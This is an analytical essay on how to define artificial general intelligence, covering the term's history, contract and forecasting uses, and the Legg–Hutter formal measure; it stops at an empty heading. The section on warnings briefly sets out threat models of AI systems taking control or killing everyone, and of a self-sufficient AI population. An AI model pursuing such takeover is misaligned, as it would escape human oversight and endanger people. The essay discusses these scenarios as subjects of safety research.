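# Defining artificial general intelligence: are adaptability and learning from mistakes enough?

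## What AGI means and the definition to be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of problems. A chess program can only play chess, while an AGI could also draft a contract, plan a house move and do jobs its builders never anticipated. Researchers roughly agree on that much, but disagree about how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform across it, and whether it has to learn as it goes. The disagreement has had practical importance for some time. Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote AGI into their partnership agreement, as Fletcher and Khan recount in *Pathways to AGI* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that its newest model might qualify, a claim that Musser examined in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

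### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and he feared that fully automated arms production would set off a new arms race. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a person in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. Such a system did not have to be conscious, as long as it could do jobs like running a mine or planning a battle without people.

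The researchers who made the phrase popular had not heard of his paper. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The term "strong AI" already existed, but Goertzel disliked its implied opposite, "weak AI", which seemed rude to people whose programs were very good at what they did. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. In a later interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he admitted that the new term lacked "pizazz".

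The book's editors contrasted AGI with what they called narrow AI, meaning programs for one specific task, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. Most of the field was working on such programs. Pei Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) traces this shift to the 1970s and 1980s, when mainstream researchers gave up on general-purpose systems, partly because such systems had proved so hard to build. The famous narrow system of the 1990s was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the new label as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. It may also have been a put-down of everyone else, which is how Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it.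 She points out that work on games later helped the whole field.

People now often use "AGI" for a machine that is smarter than any human, which confuses the range of a system's abilities with their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but does little else. The first large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next) could barely hold a conversation but would attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who makes this comparison in Musser's article, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Most researchers want some minimum level as well as range, and the *Levels of AGI* proposal from Google DeepMind grades the two separately.

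### Four kinds of definition

Most published definitions fall into one of four kinds.

- Some compare the system with people across many tasks. Google's version, as Fletcher and Khan quote it, is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".
- Others look to economically valuable work. OpenAI's charter sets the line at autonomous systems that outperform humans at most of it.
- A third group looks at how a system acquires skills. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skill.
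- The mathematical definitions score a system over many environments. Legg, with Marcus Hutter, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of them.

A system can do well on one of these four definitions and badly on another. Suppose a developer trains a system on every task in an office, one after another, until it does each as well as the staff. It does well on the first kind of definition and perhaps the second. It may do badly on Chollet's, because it needed a huge number of examples to learn each skill and nobody has yet tested it on an unfamiliar task. Fletcher and Khan observe that companies define AGI by what a product can do or replace, while adaptation, learning and the transfer of skill to new settings recur in academic definitions.

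### The two-part definition

Outside the literature, many people hold a simpler view. It has no particular author, and it goes like this:

> An AI is generally intelligent if it does acceptably in any situation it meets and gets better by learning from its own mistakes.

That sentence contains two claims. The first is that the system must perform acceptably in every situation in some range. If S is that range, p(s) is how well the system does in situation s, and a is the lowest acceptable level, then p(s) ≥ a for every s in S. We can call this the okay-everywhere bar. Excelling in one situation does not make up for failing in another, so a system that proves theorems but cannot book a train ticket does not qualify if booking a train ticket is in S. The word "any" also requires adaptation, meaning competence on a problem that neither the system nor its makers prepared for, because a wide enough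 S is bound to contain such problems.

The second claim is that the system learns from its mistakes. After getting something wrong, it does better on that problem or similar ones because of the mistake, not because an engineer fixed the system.

A system can satisfy either claim without the other. A machine could conceivably perform acceptably in every situation in S and still repeat its small errors every day for years. Machines that learn from their errors but are useless outside one activity have existed since the 1950s. But the claims partly overlap, because some situations last for months and nobody gets through them acceptably while making the same mistake throughout. The more of these situations S contains, the more the first claim includes the second.

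The definition also does not mention money, consciousness or recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that produces AI. People can learn from mistakes without redesigning their brains, as a bookkeeper does when she stops misreading a supplier's dates.

Similar views are easy to find in print. In the preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), AGI means, "loosely speaking", systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), written for the same book when it was still called "Real AI", is even closer to this view. It describes a highly adaptive, general-purpose system that acquires knowledge and skills by itself and improves its own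 cognitive ability through self-directed learning. For Voss, the defining feature of such a system is its capacity to acquire and improve skills, however few it has at the start. He acknowledges that designing for generality can reduce performance on a specific task. He writes that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients.

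Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and defines intelligence itself as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system, in this sense, has to act with incomplete knowledge and limited memory and time. A system that already holds the answer, or has unlimited time to search for it, has nothing to adapt to, so a calculator doesn't qualify however fast it runs. Xu's *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) builds on a similar idea and makes it an axiom that whatever cannot learn is not intelligent. The paper uses this to explain the field's habit of deciding, each time a machine masters a task, that the task never needed intelligence. On this account the doubters had a point, because the developers had solved the problem and the machine merely carried out their solution.

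The related published definitions concern what a system can learn to do, while the two-part definition also requires it to be okay at everything already. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007, in a passage that Wang's introduction repeats, that an AGI need not solve every kind of problem but has the potential to solve any, "given proper experience". A newly built system that is hopeless at everything could therefore count as an AGI by their account if it learns well enough, but it would not meet the two-part definition. Being okay at everything is the stricter and more unusual of the two requirements, and it makes the definition much harder to satisfy than it sounds.

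Wang also says that a good working definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. The two-part definition does well on usage and simplicity, but its boundary is unclear until "any", "acceptably" and "mistakes" are defined.

### Learning from error, before anyone said AGI

The second claim, about learning from mistakes, is older than the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. The machine's design would make it unlikely to repeat what it had done just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what had led to a reward. It would rely on the teacher to identify its mistakes. Turing had tried this on a small scale and taught his machine a few things,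 but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a program that found its own. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how it chose a move by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum:

score = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Each f measures a feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each c is a coefficient for how much that feature matters. Samuel did not know the right coefficients, so the program adjusted them as it played. At each turn, it compared the score it had given the position on its previous turn with a new score, calculated by looking ahead from the current position. If the old score was 4 and the new one was 9, the old score had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the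 features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. If the new score was lower, it did the opposite. Samuel kept the weight for being ahead in pieces fixed, because otherwise the program could have made its scores agree with each other without getting better at checkers.

The "mistake" here is a mismatch between an early guess and a better-informed one, which the program could detect before the game ended. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of machine play, such a program could play better than the person who wrote it. So a program could learn from its own mistakes by 1959, but Samuel's could do nothing else, and nobody calls it an AGI.

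### A model at work

The weights in today's language models are the modern counterparts of Samuel's coefficients. A model that an importer uses to enter supplier invoices in its accounts illustrates where a lesson can end up in such a system.

The model's weights are the numbers inside it, often many billions, that were set during training, before the importer used it. They normally don't change while the model is working. On Monday the model receives its instructions, the firm's list of accounts and the text of forty invoices. That material, together with whatever the model writes, is its context, the text and data it can take into account in one session. A model by itself only produces output, so it also needs a harness, the software that opens the files, passes their text to the model, records its entries in the ledger and stores any notes.

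Self-correction is finding and fixing an error before the task is over. Halfway through the task, for example, the model reads a due date of 04/05 as 5 April. It then finds that the goods arrived on 20 April, infers that this supplier writes the day first, and changes the entry to 4 May.

If the lesson existed only in Monday's context, it was lost when the session closed, and the model may well make the same error on Tuesday. If the harness saved a note about the supplier and loads it on Tuesday, the model gets the date right without any change to its weights. The developer might also train the model on the corrected records, which would change the weights and could carry the lesson to other customers. Or the bookkeeper might add a line about dates to the instructions, in which case she did most of the learning. Kriuk (2026) makes that last point about current models in general in the independent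 monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, arguing that they cover an enormous range of tasks but that people still do much of the adapting by choosing the prompts and the training settings.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Here, the tasks might be entering 500 old invoices whose correct entries are known. If the model gets 480 right, it scores 96%. That figure doesn't show whether the model made twenty different mistakes or misread the same date format twenty times, or whether it would have stopped making those mistakes by the second week. The score also measures the model and harness together.

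### What a judge has to decide

Anyone who wants to apply the two-part definition to a real system has to choose the situations it applies to, then a pass mark for those situations, and then a test. The order matters because each choice means little without the one before it.

1. What the verdict is for. A contract, a safety rule and a research programme may each need the line in a different place.
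2. Which situations count as "any", and which people, if any, supply the standard of comparison.
3. What level is acceptable, and whether the system must reach it in every situation or only on average.
4. How to find problems that neither the system nor its makers prepared for, and how much help the system may have with them.
5. Whether it notices and repairs its own errors during a task, without a person pointing them out.
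6. Whether it still has the lesson next week, and whether keeping it has damaged anything the system could do before.
7. Whether a system that passes on all of this could still lack something that general intelligence requires.

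## Deciding what the definition is for

People who argue about AGI mostly want the term for contracts, forecasts, research planning or warnings, and they have tried using it for all four. Someone who calls the two-part definition vague might mean that no court could apply it, that it gives researchers no goal, or that a warning would come too late if it were issued only once a system met the definition. These are different faults, and fixing one can make another worse.

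### Contracts

When two companies tie payments to an event, they need a way to tell whether it has happened. For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract clause that did not give them one.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs the clause's later history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

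At first OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, Fortune (2025) reported, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would do so too early. The charter's definition would not have restrained OpenAI much, because "most" economically valuable work could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of the wages paid. A Reuters column from early 2026, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, adds that there is work a system could do but is kept from doing by legal or ethical objections. Nobody can observe whether the system outperforms people at that work.

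The companies then tried a financial threshold. In December 2024, The Information reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that under an agreement from the previous year OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Accountants can count profits, but the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate them, which someone would have to judge before the money came in. The threshold also has little to do with general intelligence. A company could in principle earn $100 billion from a very good narrow product, and a machine that matched people at everything might earn almost nothing if competitors sold the same thing at cost.

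In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Once the panel did so, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. According to the Reuters column, it was sending Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods upon verification or after 2030, whichever came first, but would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 either way.

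A panel stops one party from judging its own case, but it still needs a standard to apply. The companies stated in February 2026 that the contractual definition had not changed, but the blog Enlightened Spectator points out that the original agreement is not public. OpenAI's public definitions had changed in the meantime. In 2023 Altman wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a different test from the charter's. In 2024 the company produced a five-level scale, from chatbots up to AI that can do the work of an organisation, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that AGI was not on it.

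Other industries have had this trouble. The Reuters column describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers take on the risk of a rare disaster in return for payments. Early bonds had opaque terms, and one dispute after a 2008 hurricane led to a five-year legal fight. Newer ones tend to use triggers like the wind speed at a specified place. Wind speed is an imperfect measure of damage, but the parties accept it because neither can dispute the reading. Similarly, part of the price in a drug company merger may depend on whether the US regulator approves a treatment by a certain date.

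OpenAI and Microsoft eventually stopped tying their agreement to any trigger and used calendar dates instead. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

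Amazon's investment in OpenAI may include a similar clause. Amazon announced early in 2026 that it would invest $15 billion, with another $35 billion to follow "when certain conditions are met". Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, had reported that the money could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. Reuters could not verify this, according to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. GeekWire found that Amazon's filing does not mention the AGI milestone, so the connection is still speculation. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI no longer makes deals that end when AGI is reached, because he expects it soon, but that would not rule out a payment that depends on reaching AGI.

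### Forecasts

A forecaster needs a question whose answer someone can eventually check. Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, has two well-known questions on general AI, and both replace the concept with a short list of tests.

The easier question opened in 2020, and an early version is Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The site now calls its subject "weakly general AI". One system must:

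- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the standard of a contest award called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
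- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its exam answers or report its progress in the game. Four separate programs packaged together would not count. A credible statement from the developers is enough to settle the question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses will vote.

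The harder question asks for the first "general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, on a rival prediction site, copies its criteria. Again one system must do everything:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
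- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A single Turing test is enough if Metaculus's administrators think it well designed, according to the copy on Longterm Wiki.

A system could pass everything on both lists and fail both halves of the two-part definition. It might build the Ferrari but be unable to follow the instructions for a bookcase. One good performance for the judges wouldn't show how often it fails on other days. Only Montezuma's Revenge explicitly tests learning, and the developers could stop the system from learning once it had explored the last room. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* similarly suggests that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might still meet the harder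 question's criteria.

People and machines that adapt and learn from their mistakes can also fail these tests. Many adults who cope with ordinary life and learn from their mistakes could not pass the programming test. A machine that copes equally well but always admits to being a machine would fail the Turing test.

The Metaculus questions can still work well for forecasting, because a list of tests gives thousands of people the same thing to predict, as long as nobody reads the forecast date as the date of AGI. In November 2025 the median forecast was November 2027 for the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and June 2033 for the harder one. By July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The forecast for the easier question had moved nine months later during a period of rapid progress, possibly because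 forecasters also have to guess when anyone will bother to run the tests.

### Research goals

Researchers choosing what to work on need a way to tell promising directions from dead ends, rather than an event that a stranger can verify. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI serves this purpose poorly too, and that the field should drop it as its guiding aim.

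The paper describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is that researchers use the same word for different goals and think they agree. They also run experiments without specifying what result would count against their hypotheses. They treat the choice of which abilities matter as technical, when it depends on what people value. They adopt goals because of luck or money, and the paper's example is OpenAI's economic definition. They leave out other disciplines and the communities who will live with the results.

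The two-part definition falls into the remaining trap, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt", after the shortcuts in software that create more work for programmers later. A developer who promises a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for, and therefore what to test. The paper lists eight things that "general" can mean, including the number of tasks a system performs, its ability to learn any task through training, and its success on data it has not seen. The word "any" in the two-part definition could cover several of these, so the definition also puts off choosing between them.

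They recommend many specific goals instead of one, with more people involved in choosing them and computing power spread over more approaches. They doubt that a better definition would make AGI a good goal, though they allow that careful work such as *Levels of AGI* might avoid some of the traps. They think people want AGI as a goal largely because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think no definition will remove the hype attached to the word.

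Their evidence that AI research has these faults is stronger than their evidence that AGI is to blame. One of their examples of exclusion is a narrow technology, image-recognition software that mislabeled Black people as gorillas.

A vague goal can also guide people by ruling out some approaches. In Musser's article, Goertzel recalls that in the lean years of the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". Researchers who still wanted to build them could tell, without a pass mark, that a better chess program would not get them there. The second half of the two-part definition, learning from mistakes, can guide research in the same way today. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, noted in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. A laboratory that took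 learning from mistakes seriously would work on those weaknesses before exam scores.

But "remember on Friday what went wrong on Monday" is a specific goal, and it would be just as good if nobody had coined the term AGI. The larger goal of AGI adds a reason to want all these abilities in one system. The real disagreement with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is over whether that is worth wanting, and a better definition won't settle it.

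### Does the growing disagreement show that the concept is incoherent?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote a critic who calls AGI "a meaningless concept". One argument for that view is that experts can now disagree about whether a given system is AGI. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving weakened this argument by pointing out that disagreement over a vague destination grows as people get nearer to it.

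Simple geometry shows why. Two people set out for "the city", one meaning the station and the other the cathedral. Suppose the buildings are a distance d apart, and the travellers approach them head-on from a distance D. The directions they want to take then differ by an angle of

2 × arctan(d / 2D)

If the buildings are 3 km apart, the angle between them is less than 6 degrees from 30 km away, so the two people can share a car. From 3 km away the angle is about 53 degrees, though neither person has changed their mind or become confused about where they are going.

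Something like this happened with AGI. In 2007, a researcher who wanted a machine that could do most jobs and another who wanted a machine that learns quickly could agree that Deep Blue was neither. Now they may disagree about whether a model that does many jobs but needed an enormous amount of training counts as AGI. So their disagreement alone doesn't show that the concept was empty.

The reply works only if the first systems to meet the rival definitions would appear close together, compared with the time it takes to reach any of them. The dates people give are not very close. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the early language models, while in July 2026 Metaculus's forecasts for even its own two questions were more than four years apart. These gaps are small compared with the decades since Turing's paper, but large for a government deciding what to do next year.

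Irving's point also doesn't answer the objection that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues care about most. They think people disagree about AGI because they want different things from AI. If so, some of them never shared the direction that my geometry assumes. The fairest conclusion is that the term was good enough for choosing a broad direction in 2007, at least for people who wanted roughly the same thing, but is too coarse for deciding whether a particular model qualifies as AGI in 2026.

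### Warnings

A person who uses "AGI" as a warning cares about what happens once it exists. Cotra, who is professionally interested in whether AI systems could take over the world, tries to avoid the term because in her view it "practically begs to be watered down". She proposes a different milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning that the AIs and their machines could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to mine the quartz, make the chips, build the power stations and repair the robots that do this work.

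Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because it is connected to the danger of AIs killing everyone. If they did so before they were self-sufficient, they would destroy themselves too. The milestone also reveals disagreements that vaguer terms hide. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, and she expects that many people who say we already have AGI would find that prediction crazy.

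Self-sufficiency could come too late to serve as a warning, though. Cotra accepts that AIs might take control while they still depend on people for physical work, and says nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of earlier milestones. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, written in spring 2026, sets them out:

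- An Automated Coder can do all of an AGI project's coding and replace its software engineers.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research and development.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median researcher.
- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
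- An Artificial Superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The early milestones matter because an AI that automates AI research could bring about all the later ones sooner, which is the worry about recursive self-improvement. They are also fairly concrete, since a company knows whether it still needs its engineers. The milestones that involve "twice as much" are harder to apply. They require that s − b = 2(b − m), where m is the median person's ability, b the best person's and s the system's, and nobody has a scale of research talent on which those subtractions make sense.

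Todd suggests a neater test for the automation of AI research, which is whether progress would slow more if the company stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers. No outsider could run that experiment, but people inside the company could make an informed guess.

The two-part definition would be a poor warning sign. Todd thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. Such a system might still be very bad at arranging a bathroom renovation, so it would fail the requirement to be okay at everything, even though what people wanted to be warned about had already begun. A system with the abilities of a steady office clerk might meet the definition without being able to take over anything, though it would affect the job market for clerks.

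### Who gains from an early or a late declaration

While the Microsoft clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Windows Central relayed press reports in 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would not obviously meet even the definition in OpenAI's own charter, since most economically valuable work is not programming. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed AGI claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent. Each company leaned towards the standard that suited its side of the contract, though Nadella may well have believed what he said.

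That motive can't explain why OpenAI suggested in September that its new model might qualify, because the amendment of April 2026 had removed it. But OpenAI has other reasons to want attention. AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, filed in October 2026 for a share sale that could raise as much as $100 billion, and that OpenAI plans its own for the following year. It also reports that investors are nervous about how much money AI companies need. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who have both declared that AGI is here, have a commercial interest in public excitement about AI. This interest is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

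Declaring AGI early can also make AI seem less alarming. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. Todd objects to such claims because he thinks people will conclude that AGI was never a big deal and stop listening to warnings. Todd has an interest here too, and says openly that he wants people to be warned.

By November 2026 Altman and Brockman had moved on to a later threshold, superintelligence. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how smart it gets, with safeguards before each step up. Those limits would not stop a company from calling its current product AGI.

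The two-part definition is best suited to judging whether someone can give a system a job without knowing in advance what the job will involve, much as an employer judges a new member of staff. It was not designed for any of these four uses. For its own purpose, people must be able to test a real system against the definition, and a developer should not be able to pass by preparing a system for that particular test. The definition doesn't have to stand up in court or predict a catastrophe.

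| Use | Checkable | Hard to game | Tied to consequences | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Essential: both parties and a court must be able to see that the event has happened | Essential, since one party usually gains from an early verdict | Helpful, but the parties may accept a rough stand-in | Essential for the life of the contract |
| Forecast | Essential: somebody has to mark the question | Important, because developers can read the criteria and train for them | Helpful; otherwise the answer may tell people little | Essential, or old and new predictions answer different questions |
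| Research goal | Needed for the smaller goals along the way | Important as soon as there is a score to chase | Needed to justify the effort | Less important: researchers should revise the goal as they learn |
| Warning | Needed early, from partial signs | Important, since companies may understate as well as exaggerate | Essential | Important, so that nobody can redefine the danger as it approaches |

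## Choosing the situations and the people to compare with

The two-part definition requires a system to do acceptably in "any" situation. Taken literally, that includes situations with no pattern to learn and situations in which every choice ends badly. No machine or person could cope with all of these, so anyone who uses the definition has to choose a range of situations. If they compare the system with people, they also have to choose which people, because a system that seems brilliant next to a random adult may seem mediocre next to a professional.

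### Why "any" can't mean every conceivable situation

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem about search. A search problem here is a set of options with hidden scores, and a search method decides which option to look at next. They proved that all methods do equally well on average over every possible arrangement of the scores. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that the original theorem covers finite sets of options and gives each arrangement equal weight.

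For example, suppose three closed boxes each contain either a coin or nothing, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to fill them. Someone opens the first box and finds a coin. Four fillings remain possible, and the second and third boxes each hold a coin in two of them, so the first coin doesn't help in choosing which box to open next. If coins tended to be in neighbouring boxes, the second box would be the better choice, but for every filling where this rule helps, there is another where it hurts.

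*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes two scientists who test the same learning methods on data they have held back. One adopts the method that made the fewest errors and the other adopts the method that made the most. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well on new cases. So learning from mistakes, the second half of the two-part definition, helps only when past mistakes are some guide to future ones.

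Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the no-free-lunch theorem to hold. Shuffling the scores among the options must always produce another problem in the set, and all the problems must be equally likely. They conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. Heights on a map don't satisfy it, for example, because shuffling them would put mountain peaks next to the seabed. But Wolpert warns that people can't choose a method just by knowing that the world is not uniform. A method works well if it fits the problems it will meet, so somebody still has to specify those problems.

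The okay-everywhere bar has a simpler difficulty. The bar depends on a system's worst case rather than the averages covered by the theorems, so no system can meet it if S contains even one hopeless situation. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses such a situation, called "hell", where the reward is zero forever whatever the agent does.

Sensible behaviour can also turn out badly in some situations. In an example from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note after each "yes" and loses it after each "no". Any intelligent player is answering "yes" by the thirteenth note, but the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence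 means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if they sometimes turn out badly. A tester should therefore choose situations where sensible behaviour usually succeeds, and try each kind more than once.

### Weighting situations by their simplicity

Legg and Hutter wanted to keep "any" as wide as possible. They start from an agent that takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. A game of chess can be an environment, and so can a job in an office. They include every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and give the simpler ones more weight. An agent's "universal intelligence" is

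Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance;
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine";
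- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit;
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is usually the best. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should continue with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next.

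The effect of the weights is easier to see with only three environments. If their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A expects rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 in these environments, and agent B expects 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2.

A: 0.2/2 + 0.9/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.4375

B: 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525

A does well in two of the three environments, but B ranks higher because it does well in the simplest one. Legg and Hutter would expect a flexible agent to do well in simple environments too. In their examples, a very basic program that remembers which actions brought rewards outranks Deep Blue, which can't exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess. But the measure is a weighted average, so success in one environment can make up for failure in another. A and B both fail the okay-everywhere bar if the lowest acceptable reward is 0.5.

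The ranking also depends on the reference machine, because an environment that a short program can describe on one machine may need a long program on another. If the complexities on a second machine are 3, 2 and 1 bits instead, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.2625, though neither agent has changed.

Changing the machine can alter K only by a limited amount, because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. In the toy case the change is only two bits, but that multiplies or divides a weight by four, which is enough to reverse the order. Hutter had earlier designed AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but that no computer could run exactly. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI designed around one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another, and that for some choice of machine, doing nothing scores almost as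 high as any policy can. They do this by choosing a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where the agent gets no further reward once it departs from the favoured behaviour. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

One reply is to allow only natural, simple reference machines. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that the machine can affect the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents, as long as the machine was simple. However, it is hard to say which machines are natural. One could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. A short translation in only one direction would not be enough. Leike and Hutter describe a rigged machine that can run the original machine's programs with at most ten extra bits, yet keeps AIXI to a fixed routine unless the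 routine's expected reward is less than a thousandth of the possible reward. They also mention a failed earlier attempt to derive a natural machine mathematically.

These results prove that bad choices exist, but not that sensible choices disagree much. Any ordinary programming language would probably rank a flexible learner above Deep Blue. But K can't be computed exactly, so nobody can use the formula to settle whether a particular model passes. Some critiques, such as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), reject the appeal to simplicity itself. Wolpert similarly complains that attempts to escape his theorems through this kind of mathematics just assume one mixture of problems over another. Legg and Hutter are right that the theorems don't apply to their measure, since it doesn't weight all environments equally, but they still have to defend their choice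 of weights.

The measure remains an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes progress in AI as an increase in a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score over all computable tasks "or another very broad set of tasks". But judging a real system requires a set of tasks that somebody can write down.

### A range of human tasks

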